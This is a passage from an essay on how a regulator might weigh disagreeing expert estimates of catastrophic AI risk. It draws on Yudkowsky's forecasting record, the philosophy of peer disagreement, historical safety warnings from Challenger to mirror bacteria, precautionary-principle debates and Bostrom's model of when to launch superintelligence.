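- In a debate in 2008, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power finding a key insight and building an AI that would rewrite itself and transform the world very quickly. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of data and computing power.
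- In the early 2010s he put the risk at around 50%, on the basis of arguments that Garfinkel thinks had large gaps.
- In the mid-2010s he relied on a mathematical argument about rational agents that later critics found to imply little about real AI systems.

Garfinkel calls these examples "cherry-picked" and says that a full review would surely look better. This selection is a serious weakness, because a perfectly calibrated person who makes 50 predictions with 90% confidence will get about five wrong, and a critic could list only those five. Without the other 45, nobody can tell that person from someone who is always overconfident. In addition, the last two cases count as errors only for readers who accept Garfinkel's criticism of the arguments.

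A record of predicting catastrophe can't contain a correct prediction of human extinction. If Yudkowsky had been right about nanotechnology, nobody would be alive to record it. People can therefore observe only false alarms, and someone who reasonably gave each of several disasters a 5% chance would probably have a record made up entirely of them. This excuse is much weaker for someone who called a disaster nearly certain.

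The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a reply that a mixed record comes with doing original work, and that most other people in the field have no comparable list of mistakes because they never made large claims. Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thinks people defer to experts mainly to find out which ideas to take seriously, and by that standard Yudkowsky has done extremely well, since many people who once ignored his concerns now share them. Ngo would correct for the overconfidence and still give Yudkowsky's view a lot of weight.

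He illustrates this with the chance that Yudkowsky is right about a few central claims. Suppose Yudkowsky puts it at 90% and all other researchers put it at 10%. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives the result 30% of the weight gets about 20%. Ngo thinks the difference between 10% and 20% is small for deciding which research to fund.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the numbers matter a lot to people who have to make decisions. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing engineered pandemics does only a ten-thousandth as much for humanity's survival as it would if AI posed no risk, because AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. If the risk from AI is below 50%, preventing pandemics keeps more than half of that value. A funder who adopted Yudkowsky's probability might stop funding pandemic prevention.

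The regulator is more in Shah's position than Ngo's, because she already takes the danger seriously and needs to know whether the risk is above or below her threshold. Being the first to see a problem is weak evidence of being good at measuring it. Garfinkel argued in later reflections that it can even count against a pioneer, because people can be early by becoming confident before the evidence justifies it. He also conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves. In July 2022, the newsletter *Future Matters* broadly agreed with Garfinkel but found some of the objections to his method plausible.

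Garfinkel's argument is also only about Yudkowsky. Garfinkel notes that many other experts are very concerned, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. People who doubted Yudkowsky have made mistakes too. The economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 debate, was closer to the truth about computing power but praised a project to build AI from hand-written facts, an approach that now looks like a dead end.

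### Weighting experts by reliability

Philosophers have studied a simpler form of the regulator's problem, in which two people disagree although they are equally well informed and have equally good judgment on the question. In an example from David Christensen, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. On the "equal weight" view, which Adam Elga defends, each should now think the other is equally likely to be right. On this view, the friend who got $43 has to judge their reliability on grounds that don't depend on the disputed answer, so she can't assume that $43 is correct and conclude that the other made a mistake.

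Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores how well each friend reasoned. If one friend did the sum correctly, her working supports $43, and she shouldn't move halfway toward the other's mistake. Like Elga's view, Kelly's gives a conclusion no extra weight for being alarming. Kelly's view tells the regulator to look at the quality of the experts' reasoning, while Elga's tells her to look at their general reliability. She can test herself by asking whether she would give the pessimist the same weight if that person, with the same training and evidence, had said 0.1%.

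There are exceptions, because an answer is sometimes so strange that it reveals an error. If one friend says that her share of a $200 bill is $450, the other can ignore her answer. Some sceptics dismiss a 99% estimate of extinction risk in the same way. But a share can't exceed the total bill, and nobody has a comparable upper limit for the risk from AI, so a high estimate is a reason to ask how the expert reached it.

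Random errors and consistent bias call for different corrections. If an expert's errors are random, the regulator should give that expert less weight. When she averages the logarithms of the experts' estimates, an expert whose typical error is twice as large as another's should get a quarter of the other's weight. If an expert is consistently too high by a known factor, she should correct the number and keep the weight, just as a person can rely on a clock that always runs ten minutes fast. Ngo's proposal for Yudkowsky is a correction of this kind, but nobody knows how large the correction should be.

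A test of reliability that both sides accept is much harder to find. Elga discusses people who disagree about abortion and about many connected moral questions, so that neither side has neutral grounds for regarding the other as equally reliable. Disagreement about AI is partly similar. Pessimists tend to think a good judge knows the arguments about AI safety, while optimists tend to think a good judge has a record of successful forecasts or experience building the systems. The regulator's choice between these qualifications therefore largely determines which estimate she adopts.

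She could reduce this problem by setting her criteria before she sees anyone's estimate and asking people on both sides to agree to them. If she still can't find a difference in reliability, equal weights are a reasonable default. Giving the pessimist more weight because a catastrophe would be terrible would count the stakes twice.

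## What happened when warnings about other technologies were heeded or ignored

Besides forecasts about AI, the regulator can consult past expert warnings of disasters from rockets, reactors, viruses and particle colliders. In most of these cases, people now know what happened.

### The Space Shuttle

Before 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

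The engineers' figure fitted the record of earlier rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. Managers set this record aside because those rockets had carried no crew. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Harry Jones describes a study that found solid-fuel boosters like the Shuttle's had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 instead, or even 1 in 10,000.

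The most specific warning concerned the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. Hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights, once to a third of the depth at which a test ring had failed. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. He argued that nobody would say a bridge had a safety factor of three because a beam had cracked only a third of the way through.

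Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Thiokol, warned in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center that NASA could lose a flight. On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who approved the launch had never heard about the engineers' objections.

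According to Harry Jones, the engineers could not prove that this launch was unsafe, and NASA's procedures required numerical data to cancel a launch. The burden of proof therefore fell on the people giving the warning, the reverse of what Price recommends.

NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after insulating foam damaged its wing. The Shuttle program had two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' figure had been right.

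Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) reports a later NASA estimate of the risk: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly improved during the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after engineers had learned from the accidents what to fix.

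Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. Engineers at the company that made the main engines put the chance of an engine causing a mission to fail at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300 and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. All of them knew the technology, so knowledge alone doesn't explain who gave the low figures.

During the Apollo programme, an analysis gave less than a 5% chance of success, but six of the seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded and nobody died in space. NASA's administrator had stopped the analysis because he feared that such numbers would do irreparable harm. Harry Jones argues that stopping it led NASA to later accept a dangerous Shuttle design without knowing the risk. But he also credits Apollo's success to the engineers' alarm about its dangers, so the warning may have helped to prevent the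 failures it predicted.

### Nuclear reactors

Early estimates of reactor risk varied even more. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts in 1957 to put the chance of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). In the 1960s, one contractor calculated that the chance was no higher than 1 in 500. Another method gave estimates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion, which the commission's regulatory staff considered useless.

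*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five accidents with damage to a reactor core in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one in every 2,000 to 5,000. Two of them, Chernobyl and Fukushima, reached the top level of the international accident scale, a rate of about one in every 5,000 to 7,500 reactor-years. The 1957 figure was therefore more than 100 times lower than the observed rate of accidents this severe, while the limit of 1 in 500 was at least ten times higher.

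This comparison is somewhat unfair to the American experts of 1957, because Chernobyl had an unstable design and no containment building, as *Hans Bethe and the Global Energy Problems* explains. The core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation because the containment worked.

A narrower dispute, over reactor shutdown systems, shows how a risk estimate can become far too low. In 1969 the consultant E. P. Epler warned that reactors might fail to shut down in an emergency about once in 1,000 attempts, because a single defect could disable all the backup systems at once. General Electric put the chance of such an accident at less than 1 in 400 trillion, although a shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. In February 1983, automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and operators had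 to stop the reactor by hand.

Suppose a reactor has five relays, any one of which can shut it down, and each relay fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in a quadrillion attempts. But if there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a manufacturing defect disables all five, the risk that they all fail is about 1 in 10,000.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents from chains of component failures. It put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion. It estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, but the later worldwide rate was four to ten times higher. Outside reviewers praised the method but, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), criticised the "soothing tones"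 of the 1975 study's summary, which ignored the uncertainty.

The NRC partly rejected the study in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. Wellock notes that the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident. Its analysis of how reactors could fail was more useful than its reassuring estimate of the overall risk. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that later research has almost always found such estimates to be dramatically too low.

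### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

A calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A).

Here X is the catastrophe, A means the safety argument is sound, and ¬A means it is flawed. A safety report provides only one number, P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound.

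Suppose a report puts that number at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the second half of the formula comes to one in a million. The total risk is then about 1,000 times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals.

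A mistake could also mean that the real risk is lower, but when the calculated risk is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. For the same reason, the chance of error lowers estimates that are close to 100%.

The regulator can apply the formula to arguments about AI. Suppose each expert's argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 10% if the argument is flawed. The optimist's estimate then rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, the pessimist's falls from 50% to 48%, and a 99% estimate falls to about 95%. The optimist's estimate rises about sixfold, although nobody has given the pessimist extra weight. But the regulator should make this correction only if the experts haven't already allowed for being wrong. Otherwise she would count the same doubt twice.

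Critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The formula therefore matters most when someone can explain how the disaster would happen.

### Dangers that scientists checked first

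Critics of particle colliders did explain how a disaster could happen. They feared the machines might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter, or a black hole that would swallow the planet. In 1999 physicists put the risk of strangelets from a new collider at Brookhaven, New York, below 2 in a billion per year. They reasoned that cosmic rays had long caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars.

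The argument that the collider was safe had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the argument had treated Earth's survival as stronger evidence of safety than it was, because nobody would have been left to observe Earth's destruction. Their corrected argument still supported the original report's reassuring conclusion, putting the risk below one in a trillion per year.

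For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, a 2008 review by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used several lines of defence:

- Any black holes should evaporate almost at once.
- If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and Earth would already have captured charged ones made by cosmic rays.
- If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either consume Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

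The safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider could all fail only if several independent mistakes had been made. Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but a number that small leaves out the chance that the argument itself is wrong. Ord and colleagues assumed that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. On those assumptions, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they wanted experts from outside physics to help assess whether it was. The collider started in September 2008 and did no harm, as would be expected whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

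In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the air. Hans Bethe soon found faults in Teller's calculations. In a report dated 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that heated air would always lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it. They still thought further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped work if the risk had exceeded about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been a real danger.

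The designers of the first atomic bomb were right that it would not ignite the atmosphere, but their successors badly underestimated a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo in 1954. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out reactions involving lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Expert calculations can fail even when the experts understand the basic theory and know that lives depend on the result.

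In the early 1970s Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Nobody had a reliable estimate of how likely this was, though biologists could test the fear directly. Berg did not go ahead, and in July 1974 he and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments.

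Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under safeguards that matched the suspected danger, such as using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976. Government researchers then gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The institutes began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, and most experiments were exempt by the early 1980s.

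James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. Even if he was right, the harm was limited because the suspension lasted only seven months and the rules changed as evidence came in. Asilomar is a good example of the burden-of-proof version, since the scientists investigated the warning without assuming it was true. Such an investigation is much easier when researchers can test the danger safely on a small scale, as they could with recombinant DNA.

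### Swine flu and famine

In early 1976, a soldier died at Fort Dix, New Jersey, from a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. About 200 other soldiers had caught it. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, wrote of a "strong possibility" of a widespread epidemic and recommended vaccinating the whole country. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), an account written at the government's request, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg report that experts' private estimates of the chance of an epidemic ran from 2% to 20%.

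In March 1976, President Gerald Ford adopted a plan to vaccinate Americans against swine flu. Russell Alexander, a member of the government's vaccine advisory committee, suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. Others replied that flu might spread too fast for that. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people starting in October, but the pandemic never came. It suspended the campaign in December because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about 1 in 100,000 recipients. About 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died.

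The forecast's failure doesn't prove that preparing was a mistake. A 2% chance of 100,000 deaths amounts to 2,000 expected deaths, far more than the vaccine caused. Neustadt and Fineberg make the stronger criticism that officials combined the decision to produce the vaccine with the decision to use it. If officials had kept these separate, they could have prepared for a pandemic and then reconsidered as the months passed without new outbreaks.

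Forecasts of mass famine were much more confident. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The brothers William and Paul Paddock had already proposed in *Famine 1975!* (1967) that the United States withhold food aid from countries they considered beyond saving, including India.

The famine predictions rested on a clear mechanism, that the population was growing faster than the food supply. But farmers were already planting new high-yield wheat, and India's harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Famines in Bangladesh and Ethiopia killed many people in the 1970s, but nowhere near hundreds of millions. Following the Paddocks' advice could have caused the deaths they predicted. Fear of overpopulation also helped justify India's 1976 sterilisation campaign,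 in which officials coerced many people into the operation.

Ehrlich claimed that no emergency programme could prevent mass famine, so the later success in increasing food production is evidence against his forecast. Defenders of such warnings can say that alarm encouraged governments to increase production, but the wheat research behind the increase had begun in Mexico in the 1940s.

### Researchers who turned against their own project

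A more recent warning, about mirror bacteria, has no outcome yet. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, an international group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to eat them.

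One objection is that mirror bacteria would starve because they couldn't digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the microbiologist Deepa Agashe answers by pointing to photoautotrophs, bacteria that live on light and simple nutrients, most of which have no mirror form.

According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the scientists who warned about mirror life had worked towards creating it, but they lost enthusiasm as they discussed the idea with researchers in other fields and decided against it. Self-selection can't explain why they changed their minds. Their warning went against their own research interests, which makes it more credible, though they could all still be relying on the same mistaken argument.

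Mirror life doesn't exist, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) reports that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years. The scientists who warned about it believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes how some researchers want a ban or tight restrictions. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends openness and cooperation with China, because any country could cause a global catastrophe.

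Biologists would also give up relatively little by stopping work toward mirror cells now. Chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without living mirror cells, and researchers can test how immune systems respond to those molecules. AI companies would have to give up much more to stop developing advanced AI, so agreement among biologists doesn't show that AI developers could agree as easily.

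### What separated good warnings from bad

All of these warnings had a mechanism, so having one is not enough. The warnings that came true also had direct evidence that the mechanism had begun to operate:

| Warning | Evidence available at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle seals | Erosion on earlier flights | *Challenger* was lost |
| Reactor shutdown | Relays disabled by a shared defect | Automatic shutdown failed at Salem |
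| Swine flu | One outbreak that didn't spread beyond the base | No pandemic |
| Mass famine | Food shortages, but also rising wheat yields | No famine on the predicted scale |
| Atmosphere, gene-splicing, colliders | No sign of the feared reaction or disease | No disaster |
| Mirror bacteria | No mirror cells to study | Unknown |

Direct knowledge of the system also helped. Price notes that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has yet built the kind of AI that pessimists fear most. But expertise did not guarantee good judgment. General Electric knew its own reactors and William Paddock was an agronomist, yet both were wrong. Extreme confidence was a bad sign in optimists, such as NASA's managers, and in pessimists, such as Ehrlich.

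These patterns come from a few cases that people remember because of how they ended. Before *Challenger*, NASA had waived its restriction on flying with the faulty seals six times in a row, and all six flights returned safely. Anyone who judged the engineers' warning by that record would have counted six false alarms. Harry Jones adds that hindsight bias led the official inquiries to make the causes look more obvious than they had been.

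None of these cases involved human extinction. NASA made the Shuttle safer after losing two crews, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Collider physicists partly avoided this problem by studying distant stars, whose survival does not depend on whether anyone is alive on Earth. AI regulators have no comparable record of other civilisations that built AI more capable than themselves.

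## What it costs to act on pessimistic estimates

While the regulator holds back, people die every day of diseases that a better AI system might have helped to cure, and enforcing a ban can itself do harm. Her calculations have mostly left out these harms by setting the value of holding back at zero.

### The paralysis objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein bases the best-known objection to the precautionary principle on harms like these. He does not object to weak versions of the principle, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions require authorities to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm, and anyone who wants to carry it out must first prove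 it safe. The Wingspread Statement leans this way, since it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Many versions fall in between, and *Precautions & nature* (Sunstein, 2008) counts at least twenty definitions.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all". If an agency keeps a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe, some patients may die for lack of it. The delay is risky too, so a strong principle forbids the agency both to approve the drug and to refuse it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at one danger at a time, mind losses more than missed gains, and tend to believe that nature is harmless unless humans interfere.

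The philosopher Daniel Steel takes this as half of a dilemma. According to Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, critics say that weak versions are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions contradict themselves. A common reply is that the principle should apply only to dangers with a minimum amount of evidence behind them. Steel answers that the side effects of a precaution may have that much evidence behind them too. His own solution in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* is proportionality, which has two parts:

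- Consistency: a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- Efficiency: people should choose less costly precautions over more costly ones.

Suppose the regulator restricts every activity for which experts can describe a plausible route to catastrophe. Her rule would restrict advanced AI, but it may also count against a worldwide ban on AI, if enforcing the ban could plausibly lead to a permanent dictatorship. That would violate consistency. She could switch to a milder measure with no plausible route to catastrophe, like compulsory testing, or demand better evidence before she calls a route plausible. Either change would let her act, but she would still have to judge how plausible each route is, and experts who disagree about AI may also disagree about the risk of dictatorship.

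Sunstein himself later proposed a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" in *Laws of Fear* (2005), for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Regulators should then guard against the worst case, much as under maximin, but they must first work out what the precaution would cost and consider what new dangers it would create. This principle suits AI better than the strong versions do.

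### What people would give up

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) comes closest to counting the lives at stake. It notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If safe AI could prevent 1% of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 620,000 more deaths. AI might also help prevent other catastrophes, such as wars and attacks with engineered viruses. If those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and safe AI would halve it, a ten-year delay adds about half a percentage point to the total extinction risk. The delay would make humanity safer only if it lowered the extinction risk from AI by more than that.

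*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates what AI companies' customers would lose. Gan models the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outdoing the best human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as judgements, not measurements. The developer could instead put all its computing power into safety research first and then follow its original development path up to a year late, using any spare computing power for more safety research. In Gan's main case, this lowers the risk to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

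That looks like a small sacrifice for such a large reduction in risk, but it depends on safety research working well. The developer in Gan's model can keep the monthly risk below about 1% and finish no more than a year late only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as in the central estimate. Many pessimists hold their view because they doubt that safety research will work that well. If they are right, a year's delay reduces risk less than Gan calculates, and a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

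How soon a rival would catch up is uncertain. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader who pauses alone is overtaken after about 12 months, but this result largely follows from the model's assumption that a rival needs 12 months to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Losing the lead doesn't necessarily make a pause a mistake, though. Roussel and colleagues calculate thresholds of catastrophic risk above which pausing is a country's best response to its rival.

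Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt instead. Their draft agreement shows how much control this might take. It would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than several well-known models had used by 2025. Inspectors would monitor training runs above a hundredth of that limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up benefits and America's lead, and would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they expect the present course to carry a greater risk of such rule.

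Bostrom lists other ways in which a pause could go wrong:

- It could come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters.
- An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ends.
- A temporary ban could become permanent.

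He calls these possibilities plausible but gives no probabilities for them, so the list is a stronger reason to design a pause carefully than to reject one.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Without some major medical advance, everyone alive today will die within a few decades, so he asks how much risk of immediate death they should accept for a much longer life. He counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for another paper.

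His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that AI kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

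which holds for any x below 97%. This is the regulator's old threshold, B/(B + L), with a loss of 40 years and a gain of 1,360. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The more useful models allow for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year. Another year's wait therefore increases life expectancy only if it lowers the risk from AI by roughly 2.5 percentage points. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of those who die while waiting would have died in the launch.) The best delays are:

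| Yearly fall in the risk | 1% risk today | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | None | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | None | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Each year's fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%. At that rate, it is best to launch when the risk reaches about 19%. If the regulator believed her linear pool of 17%, she would therefore launch at once, but if safety research halved the risk every year, she would wait about two years and four months. So she needs to know how fast safety research is progressing as well as how dangerous AI is now.

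The best delay also depends on Bostrom's other assumptions. In the table's first row, a person facing a 50% risk should launch immediately. If that person also values each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay is 29 years. If life after AI would be twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

Bostrom suggests moving quickly toward superintelligence and then pausing briefly before putting it into use, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk at first falls at a rate of 70% a year, then 25%, then 5%. The best pause before release is about four months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%. He also says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

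### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this disclaimer isn't enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He suggests that few would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. And he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population, though not everyone, to agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

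The objection about future generations greatly changes the numbers. Suppose the regulator also counts 100 future generations, each as large as today's population, whose members live 73 years with or without AI. Extinction would then destroy another 7,300 years of life for every person alive now, while a short delay would take nothing from these future people. If safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the risk below which she should launch at once falls from 19% to about 3.6%, so at 17% she should now wait.

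In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic made the same point more bluntly, saying the choice of ethical framework had predetermined the answer. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future, and that he had examined the other perspective in earlier papers. The critic agreed that governments favour the living, but said this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

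*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier paper that takes humanity's future into account, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to risk more. A few per cent is still above the regulator's median and close to her 5% threshold. The gap between a 97% limit and a 3% limit comes mainly from whose lives people count and what choices they have, so surveying AI experts can't close it.

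### Why a dangerous future is worth less

Counting future people makes extinction a greater loss, but how much greater depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad shows that this creates a problem for pessimists. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks unchanged, they gain

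(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The first bracket is the increase in the chance of surviving this century. The second is the value of surviving it, which includes this century and everything expected to follow. The risk r appears in both and cancels out. Halving this century's risk therefore always gains half a century's worth of value:

| Risk in every century | Value of the future | After halving this century's risk | Gain |
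|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99v | 99.5v | 0.5v |
| 20% | 4v | 4.5v | 0.5v |
| 50% | 1v | 1.5v | 0.5v |

If the risk of extinction is high in every century, a precaution taken now is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves would probably end soon anyway. A pessimist who expects every century to be as dangerous as this one should therefore use a higher probability p and a smaller loss L than an optimist would. Someone who combines the pessimist's probability with the optimist's expectation of a long future overstates the case for caution.

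The usual reply is that this century may be unusually dangerous compared with later ones. Suppose the risk is r this century and s in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains f × r × v/s, where v is the value of one century. With a 20% risk now and 0.1% per century later, halving this century's risk gains 100 centuries' worth of value. If the later risk is 5%, it gains only two. Thorstad answers that the reply works only if the risk falls very low and stays there for a very long time, and he thinks the arguments that it will are weak.

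Some people expect safe superintelligence to lower the risk of catastrophe by protecting humanity from other dangers. If they are right, the future is worth a great deal, which favours building superintelligence cautiously. But it also counts against a permanent ban, because humanity would then never reach the safer period. Thorstad's result also doesn't diminish the interests of people alive today, and half a century's worth of value for billions of people is a large gain.

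### Pessimists who want opposite things

If the regulator gives pessimists extra weight, she still has to ask what they are pessimistic about. Some mainly fear that people will lose control of AI, and often want to slow or stop its development. Others fear that criminals or terrorists will misuse it, and want companies to keep powerful models secret. People who fear that a small group will use AI to seize power may instead want many organisations to have access to powerful models, with nobody able to shut the rest out.

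A regulator who gives pessimists extra weight still has to decide how much to give each one, because a policy can reduce the risk that one pessimist fears and increase the risk that another fears. Suppose one pessimist sees a 20% chance of losing control of AI, while another sees a 20% chance of a permanent dictatorship. A single government project with a monopoly on advanced AI might halve the first risk and double the second. The regulator would expect the project to do more harm than good if she weighted the two pessimists equally, but more good than harm if she gave the first three times the weight of the second.

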